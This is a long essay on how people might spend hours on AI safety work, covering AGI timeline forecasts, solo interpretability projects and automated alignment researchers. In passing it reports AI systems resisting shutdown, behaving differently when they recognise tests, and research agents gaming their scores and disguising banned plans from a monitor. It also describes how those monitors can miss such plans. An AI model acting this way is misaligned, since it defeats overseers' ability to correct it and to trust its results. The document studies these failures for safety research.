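This discount doesn't apply equally to all work. In Cotton-Barratt's direct model, only the total amount of work done before the deadline matters, so an hour of research in 2027 counts the same as an equally useful hour in 2031, however fast the field grows. An early hour is worth more only if it leads to more hours of work later or makes those hours more productive. Recruitment does this, and so does research that other people need before they can take their next step. Todd also notes that some work has to be done in sequence, so 100 people working for one year achieve much less than 10 people working for ten. Applying both the growth discount and the threefold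 leverage may count the small size of today's field twice.

Lawsen listed several considerations on the other side, and Todd accepted that work can become more valuable as AGI gets closer. People working just before AGI arrives will know much better what it looks like. Research leaders may achieve more in a larger field full of junior people who need direction. Work done after AGI arrives probably has some value. A PhD also removes the least experienced years of a career instead of postponing the best ones.

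### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord returns to the subject in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), where he argues that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed experts disagree widely and many are themselves very uncertain. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years away.

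Ord's main example of a forecaster with short timelines is Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was lead author on *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Ord cites Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Quoting only "2030" would leave out a one-in-ten chance of arrival within about a year and a one-in-ten chance of a wait of more than 25 years.

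Ord thinks that people already working on AI probably undervalue projects that take five years or more to pay off. His list includes:

- founding a research field or an organisation
- building a movement
- writing a book
- foundational research
- a PhD or a major career change
- rising through a government or a large organisation
- training promising students.

Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009, has since attracted more than 10,000 members. These successes are Ord's own examples, so they show that slow projects can achieve a great deal, but not how often they do.

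Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to go from planning to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would be without the risk of being too late. A person's best option is often several times as good as the next, so Ord guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after this correction.

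Ord notes that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that for direct work this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. The table adds the effect of neglectedness to his example. It shows how much more valuable the book must be than an immediate project, as a multiple, if both take the same effort.

| Chance of arrival within five years | Equal leverage | Three times the leverage within five years |
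|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 |

At Ord's 20%, the choice depends mainly on how good the book is. At 80%, the book would have to be worth 13 times the person's best immediate project, and few people will be able to write one that good.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The Kokotajlo distribution in Ord's essay is already out of date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The August edition, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reported only slightly shorter forecasts. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, then put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

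Forecasts changed substantially on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. Lifland's median forecast for it moved from about 2030 to 2027.

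The largest cause was a METR report of 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Under the forecasters' own model, the chance of such a large effect by that month was less than 4%. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence. The trend also depends on which models one counts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump with no change in the underlying rate, but that adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules this out.

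Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He found that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results projected. He used little if any data from Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed data. The two sides are therefore partly describing different companies, and Anthropic could be moving faster than its rivals.

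Other forecasters shortened their timelines by less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he expected something close to one by the end of 2028 unless someone slowed development. According to Mother Jones, most people in AI safety still thought the most extreme risks were a few years away, not months.

Whether the paper or the programme ranks higher depends on the forecast. On Ord's distribution, early arrival is so unlikely that the programme ranks higher even with threefold leverage and a later date only four years away. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 35% to 65%, so the chance of arrival within two years is at least that high. At 35%, the programme ranks higher if the later date is six years away, but if it is four years away, the programme ranks higher only with equal leverage.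 At 65%, the programme ranks higher only with equal leverage and the six-year date. Anyone who finds the 65% figure convincing probably expects the later date to be less than six years away, which further strengthens the case for the paper.

The AI Futures Project's figures also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of early arrival without a slowdown, and you think there is a 20% chance that governments or companies will impose a slowdown long enough to prevent early arrival, your estimate would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. A change of that size can change which project ranks higher.

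Mowshowitz warns against any plan that would take too long if the crucial events come in 2027, and against any plan that fails if they come later. One person can rarely meet both conditions with a single project. Expecting AI too early is the easier mistake to correct. Lawsen observed that someone who works on quick projects can take up slower ones if AI turns out to be further off, but someone who planned for a later arrival can no longer switch once AGI is here.

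## Interpretability as a project for one person

Someone who wants results within a year or two, or who has only evenings free, can start an interpretability project without an employer. Anyone can download a small language model for free, run it on a single graphics processor, and inspect and change the numbers inside it. It is harder to find out whether the resulting explanation of the model's behavior is true and whether anyone needs it.

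### A sample project on a small open model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) studied how small language models match pronouns to names. After "when mia was at the park," the model should continue with "she", and after "when leo ran to the beach," with "he". A first project could try to explain the same behaviour in any small open model.

A language model gives every possible next word a score. The researcher can start by writing a few hundred prompts of this form and recording how much higher the right pronoun scores than the wrong one. Suppose the average difference is 3.0.

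Quick tests come next, because they may settle the question. The researcher changes the name, adds a second name or rearranges the sentence, and sees which changes flip the pronoun. The researcher can also read the reasoning that some larger models write out before they answer. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes an investigation that ended at this stage. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was simply confused, because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When the team added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so the team did not need to examine its internals.

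If the simpler tests don't answer the question, the researcher examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict a property, in this case whether the name is male or female. If the probe also works on names left out of its training, the information is present at that point in the model, though the model may not use it.

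The researcher has to intervene to find out what the model uses. In activation patching, they run the model on the sentence about Mia but replace one component's activations with those from the sentence about Leo. If the answer flips to "he", that component carries information about the name. The components to test are mostly attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and neurons, which transform the information at each word separately. A circuit is the set of components and connections mainly responsible for the behaviour.

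The researcher then tests the circuit by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero or fixing them at their average. Ablating everything outside the circuit shows how much of the behaviour the circuit can produce alone:

faithfulness = (lead with the circuit alone − lead with everything ablated) / (lead of the full model − lead with everything ablated)

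If the lead is 0.2 with everything ablated and 2.3 with the circuit alone, the circuit recovers 2.1 / 2.8 = 75% of the behaviour. The reverse test is to ablate only the circuit, which should make the behaviour collapse.

That 75% depends on details of the method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, seemingly reasonable changes to the method often changed the score significantly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing ways of finding circuits, therefore measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and reports two summaries. The first is the area under the curve, which is larger when circuits perform well while small. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller when circuits behave like the full model. If the researcher leaves out components that push towards the wrong pronoun, the lead might rise to 3.6 and faithfulness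 to 1.21, which improves the first summary but worsens the second.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test, because it checks the explanation of what each component does. Suppose that, according to the explanation, one attention head passes on only the gender of the name. Its activations for Mia should then be interchangeable with its activations for Rita. The researcher makes every swap consistent with the explanation, throughout the network, and checks whether the model still performs. Chan, who helped develop the method, wrote in 2023 that under this test a well-known circuit recovered only about half of the model's performance. The circuit handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave the bag to", where the next word should be "Mary".

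A good explanation should also predict something the researcher has not yet seen. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced how a model trained on Python code decides whether to close one bracket or two. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over the text and compares the average with a threshold. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the team predicted that the model would fail on long lists. It failed, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

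### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

The bracket circuit is an example of ambitious interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks completely. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had the same goal but gave it up during 2025. They now try to solve particular safety problems by whatever method works, and they think most additional interpretability researchers who share their goals should do the same.

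In the DeepMind team's approach, a project needs a "North Star", meaning a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, but largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The North Star here is to stop models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in one current model. Subtracting the vector might also have removed or added something else, which the DeepMind team thinks is important to check but unlikely to explain the result.

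The team made the change partly because models now do things worth investigating, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks, which older models hardly did. A complete explanation of how a model works also still looked far away. When a researcher disables one component, others often compensate, so the experiment gives a misleading result. The team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a short list of recognisable concepts. It kept making the rewriting more accurate without learning how accurate it needed to be to be useful. The team learned more from practical tests. It had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were, however, good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

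Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on the bracket circuit, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue. He compares understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, and thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working, or at least to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

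Gao cites his team's sparse models as evidence of progress. The team forced most of each network's weights to zero (all but about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models), which left each neuron with few connections. Circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall performance. The circuit that selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections, while the well-known circuit for "Mary" has more than two dozen entire attention heads and still leaves out the neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team built new models that were easier to interpret rather than explaining existing ones.

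He also admits that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. Gao sees this as plenty of room to improve. But it makes the work harder for a newcomer, who can't use a test that gives everything zero to tell whether this month's explanation is better than last month's.

A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is a coherent goal, because no person can hold all the detail in a large model, and answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If the aim is only a more reliable answer than other methods give, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. Another reader thought that the pragmatic approach can ultimately achieve less. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding deception, the model may learn to hide it from the detector,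 and deception might be harder to hide from a deeper explanation of the model. That reader had in mind ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

In the comments on the DeepMind post, the researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing research by its expected path to impact. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and he thinks planning for a payoff within ten years steers people away from discoveries like theirs. Rohin Shah replied that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work, which can greatly reduce the risk from AI. Ngo later clarified that his harshest remarks were about other parts of AI safety, and that interpretability was one of only two areas that seemed robustly good to him. The DeepMind team had already agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it expects too many to do so anyway because they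 enjoy it.

A later critique, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that when measured results decide which projects continue, work that takes extra effort to look inside a model has to beat simpler methods that do not. The projects that beat those methods continue, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. This is a real danger, though the proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment that the DeepMind post cites, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* objects that the pragmatic approach has no overall plan of its own, whereas complete explanation might one day guarantee that an AI is honest. Nanda had already offered a modest answer in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), where he treats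 interpretability as one safeguard among several.

An ambitious project can also have a deadline. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives its theoretical programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Counting smaller benefits, he thinks the next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the programme fails, he expects a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. These are guesses by the person in charge, and they cover the whole organisation, so one contributor's share of the reduction would be a fraction of 0.4 percentage points.

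The DeepMind team recommends methods that one person can afford, such as prompting and probes, but it distrusts very small language models, the ones a person working alone can most easily study, because they differ too much from the most capable models. It wants a convincing North Star and proxy task before anyone relies on them. ARC thinks nobody will explain a model with billions of parameters until explaining one with a few hundred is easy. A person who expects transformative AI within five years has good reason to pick a safety problem in the largest open model they can run. Someone who expects it later, or expects AI agents to scale up methods developed on small models, has a better case for starting small.

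### What an outsider can add

Small unexplained models are the easiest place to begin. The Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers a tiny trained network most months, with a starter notebook. In one puzzle, the network counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. These puzzles are exercises, but ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection released in January 2026, contains networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters that remain mostly unexplained. The largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters and outputs the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. Several of those 5 track the largest number so far while ignoring particular recent ones. Most of the other 11 are too densely connected for the same approach to work.

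ARC has an unusually clear standard for an explanation. The explanation should let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as they could by running it on random inputs with the same computing power. For a 10-parameter network, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 in a handful of steps, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. Doing the same for the 432-parameter network is an open challenge, and ARC would consider success a major breakthrough.

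In 2026 ARC and the competition site AIcrowd ran a contest on a related problem, predicting the average outputs of networks with random weights. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry, a security engineer who finished 133rd of 311, describes the first phase. One team replaced the approximations in the standard formula method with exact values and found that it would still have placed only about fifth, a useful negative result because it limits how much refining the formulas can help. Another participant used their own computing time to produce two public datasets, one covering 500,000 networks, and at least three entrants used them. Phase 2 closed on 17 October. Random networks have no goals or hidden behaviour, so the contest is preparation for the problem ARC cares about.

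Replication can be more valuable than a new result. Drori rebuilt the sparse-model experiments at a small scale and mostly confirmed the main finding, that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then tested the circuit-finding method on a nonsense task in which male names should be followed by "is" and female names by "when". It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned this. In another test, the original model usually chose the right pronoun even when both people in a sentence had the same gender. Many of the extracted circuits got almost all of these sentences wrong because they relied on the second name. Drori concluded that the circuit-finding method is flawed, and that these results are little evidence about sparse training itself.

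He released his code, which trained models about three times faster than the original in his tests. By July, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) was using two of his models alongside OpenAI's. Drori had help from two mentors during a fellowship at Anthropic. The computing was modest. His widest model has about 450 million weights, nearly all of them zero, and trained on 2 billion tokens (short pieces of text). At the usual six operations per weight per token, that is 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 15 hours on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. The searches for good settings and the hundred repeated extractions required additional computing.

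Tools help when they remove an expensive step. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of its computations as sparse autoencoders do, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly from the neurons. Someone who can't afford to train a sparse autoencoder may be able to work without one.

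Chan's list also included turning half-finished results into papers. He thought much of the value he had added over the previous year and a half came from doing this, for work that included the causal scrubbing posts and a study of how a small network learns modular arithmetic. The job is to work out what the result shows, run the missing comparisons and explain it to people who did not work on the project. It suits someone who has already written papers, perhaps in another field. Chan was unsure how it compares with doing more research, and whether time spent writing just replaces time spent on research.

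Chan is much more cautious about research agendas. A good list of problems saves many newcomers weeks of searching, but a bad one sends them all in the wrong direction. He thinks that many newcomers write agendas without knowing the subject well enough, and suggests completing at least one conference-level project and a review of a related area first. That might take someone with ten hours a week a year or more, but they can write up a single well-tested problem in the meantime.

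### What is out of reach

Only the companies that make the most capable closed models, and the people they let in, can see the models' internals and training records. Lindsey's team could study Sonnet 4.5's activations before its release, and the DeepMind team searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour. DeepMind researchers don't have this access to other companies' models. When the nonprofit Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the instruction was clarified, Nanda's team could only speculate about the cause.

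Outsiders can send prompts to closed models, and they can also probe and steer open ones. The DeepMind team believes its approach works outside companies too, partly because simple methods need less computing power, but it mostly left questions of access out of its post. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working, so a part-timer who wants to learn as quickly needs a smaller question.

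Scale is a barrier for companies as well, and an individual will not overcome it by renting more processors. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they say such models are very inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

### Where the chain from hours to reduced risk breaks

An hour of interpretability work reduces risk only if the finding is true, someone uses it, and that person would not soon have got it elsewhere.

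Many interpretability findings go unused. A correct account of how a tiny model matches pronouns matters only if it improves a method that someone applies to a model that could do harm. The people who could apply it mostly work at AI companies, and the DeepMind team warns that these people will not adopt anything too complicated, since each extra part slows experiments and leaves more room for bugs. Before starting, a researcher could usefully ask one of them what they would do differently if the project succeeded. If the answer is nothing, the main benefit is the researcher's own training, which may still justify a first project but probably not a fourth.

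A weak metric is harder to notice because the work appears to be going well. Drori switched from average to zero ablation early on because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected the change had made them less faithful. In ARC's contest, one participant calculated that the 50 networks with public scores were unusually easy, and that a set this easy would come up by chance only about 1 time in 500. Methods tuned to them may therefore do worse on the 50 hidden networks. Trying for a few hours to make the method succeed on a meaningless task, as Drori did, can prevent months of work based on a false explanation.

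Other people may also reach the same result first. Two teams in the contest independently constructed the same set of 66,048 directions for sampling inputs, so almost nothing would have been lost if either team had not done this work. Large labs are more likely to finish first, since they see new models earlier and can put several people, or many AI agents, on a promising question. The DeepMind team advises choosing topics that few have explored and expects many people to pursue any finding that attracts wide attention. Labs rarely announce what they are working on, so an outsider often can't tell whether a lab is pursuing the same question. Replications carry less of this risk, because a second independent answer is useful even after someone else has published the first.

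## What automated researchers do to the value of a research hour

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses experiments with little human help. In two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026, such agents did better than human safety researchers on tasks that a computer could score within hours. Many projects that suit a person with free evenings can also be scored this way.

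### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes a test on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and they will not always know which answers are right. To imitate this, researchers let a small, weak model teach a larger one. The teacher labels the training examples and makes mistakes, and the larger model has to learn the task from those labels. The researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

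performance gap recovered = (student's score after weak teaching − teacher's score) / (student's score after training on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the 20-point gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. They shared findings on a forum and could send predictions to a server that returned a score. The experiment cost about $18,000 including model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

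Overall, the agents cost about as much as the two researchers' time. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, worth $16,800 at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid researchers in its later study. The agents worked seven times as many hours. They were also free to invent methods, while the humans tuned existing ones.

The 0.97 is probably inflated too. Wen, Qiu and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions, and they admit in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the experiment, that this made the test data more like practice material. Results on new tasks are more informative. The best method, with its settings retuned but its design unchanged, recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the code results worse. When the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems,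 the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The team made only one attempt and suspects that its implementation was poor.

Human researchers still made a large difference with nine short suggestions, which gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and scored somewhat under 0.69, almost three times the human score. Prescribing a detailed workflow made the agents perform worse.

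The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and ignored the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. Some changed one prediction at a time and used the changes in the score to work out the right answers. The researchers disqualified these entries but had not foreseen any of the tricks.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

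In the broader August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score.

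The score is the share of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one that a method closes, averaged over several benchmarks. A method must improve every benchmark to score above zero. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models.

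For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the ten faults. They couldn't revise a proposal after seeing its score, while the agents typically made more than 150 scored attempts per fault. Picking the best of that many noisy scores also inflates the winning score.

Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives human proposals scores of 51% and 68%, compared with 82% for the best agent method in that run. So on the safety score alone, a person with eight hours and no feedback got about four fifths as far as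 the agents did in 163 attempts.

Across the seven faults, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents working for that long use 32 agent-hours, which cost about $128 at the study's rate of $4 an hour. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The $4 covers only the use of Claude, not the computing for training, so it is not comparable with April's $22.

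Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human proposal with 30 in which they did not, and the results were similar. This seems to conflict with the April finding that hints helped. One possible explanation is that the August agents began with a survey of published methods, which may already have supplied the variety that the hints provided in April. When the team removed that survey in a single run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%.

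The fixes also made the models worse at following instructions, which the headline scores don't reflect. The appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper shows that instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged a model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that a method failed this check only if the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points.

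In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Sonnet's result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but both figures come from the audit that Sonnet spent those 60 hours optimising for. The study did not test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

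A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan so the reviewer would not recognize it. The monitor was a copy of Opus 4.8 and relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it would probably miss an agent that didn't write down its plans there.

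### Research inside the laboratories

Everyday research is messier than these experiments, and the companies' own figures show slower progress there. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that none of the measured work was fully autonomous. It also reports that about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety in one week in July, compared with 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out itself.

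These shares don't translate directly into speed. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026).

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Such code is usually easier to test than a research idea, so agents don't always do well on work with a clear measure of success. Part of the overall rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

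People still supply most of the direction. The September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning was a very small share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and that a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that staff working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for the two latest models, but that some pre-training researchers had developed ideas for the newer model in conversation with an agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

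### Which hours lose value and which gain it

Agents change two of the factors multiplied earlier to score projects. They raise output per hour, but they lower the share of that output that wouldn't have happened anyway, because other people can run the same agents on the same problem. The table uses invented figures for someone with 300 hours.

| Project | Finished pieces per hour | Share that would not otherwise happen | Pieces added |
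|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a public benchmark score, without agents | 0.02 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Improving a public benchmark score, with agents | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Building a new test, without agents | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Building a new test, with agents | 0.02 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

Agents make the person five times as fast at improving the benchmark score, but the work is worth less than before because the share that would not otherwise happen (the third column) falls more than fivefold. Agents only double the speed of building a test, but that work becomes worth twice as much because its share stays at 0.6. The result depends on how far this share falls, which is hard to observe from outside a laboratory.

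This fits what Wen and colleagues concluded from their own experiment. They expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without gaming. Some of that work is small enough for a part-timer. Before admitting a benchmark to the August study, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 model answers by hand, which could be done in an evening or two. They also list problems that agents can't yet work on because no benchmark exists, such as failures too new or too rare for anyone to have measured.

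Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why people shouldn't simply delegate this work as well. They consider how a company would decide that its next model is safe. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect measures, judge how much they can learn from each, and combine the evidence. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but it can be as high as 10% if the errors come from the same mistaken assumption.

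Agents could make both tasks harder. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents also make some errors that few people would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model under examination.

Even if a skill becomes more valuable, a particular person may not be good at it. Bowkis and colleagues stress that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, and a newcomer's will often be worse than average. Good measures also have no effect unless a developer adopts them, so it is worth first asking a likely user whether they would, as with an interpretability result.

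The value of choosing problems is less secure than the value of checking answers. Wen and colleagues suspect that many cheap attempts can make up for weaker judgement about which ideas are promising. Anthropic has also compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The test probably favours Claude, because researchers are more likely than usual to go wrong at difficult points, but five months is a short time for such a rise. Checking may hold its value for longer, though Wen and colleagues already spend far less time verifying the agents' methods than they would need to invent them.

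### Handing interpretability to agents

Agents already use interpretability tools to achieve other goals. One of the April methods trained a probe on the larger model's activations to find a direction associated with true answers, and recovered 0.93 of the gap. In August, agents used steering to produce less sycophantic training examples. In both cases, an outside score showed whether the tool had worked.

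Explaining a model is harder to score. An agent could search for circuits with the highest faithfulness, but Drori's nonsense task showed that a circuit can perform well and explain nothing. An agent making 150 attempts would have many chances to find such a circuit, and it would report a high score whenever it did.

Someone who wants to delegate a project like the one on pronouns should therefore build the controls first, such as a nonsense task that the method should fail, a set of prompts that the agent never sees, and a requirement to predict a mistake the model has not yet made. It is harder for a false explanation to meet ARC's standard for its tiny networks, which requires an explanation to compete with random sampling. But that standard is also the kind of numerical target that agents pursue well, so a person working on it by hand should expect competition from them.

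### One person with many agents

Cheap agents may instead make an individual's hours worth far more. Someone with ten hours a week used to spend most of them writing code and waiting for experiments, and could now hand much of that to agents. Wen and colleagues suggest using agents to find out which methods usually fail or which implementation details matter, questions that few researchers have time to answer. Anthropic has released the code for both experiments. In an OpenAI survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

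A small project is affordable for many people with technical jobs. At $22 per agent-hour:

- 40 agent-hours, enough for one agent to work a full-time week, cost $880
- 240 agent-hours, the maximum for one fault in the August study, cost $5,280
- one agent-hour for each of a part-timer's 300 hours a year costs $6,600.

A project that trains no models should cost less, since the $22 figure includes training. AI labs can still outspend any individual. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day, which is more than the whole April experiment cost.

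The person's attention is the tighter limit. If choosing the question, setting up controls and checking results take 40% of a project, and agents do everything else instantly, the person finishes at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as many projects. For a tenfold gain, the human part would have to shrink to 10%. The August agents produced about 160 methods per fault. Reading the write-ups for one fault, at half an hour each, would take 80 hours, or two months of part-time work. Most people would have to rely on automated screening and read only the top few.

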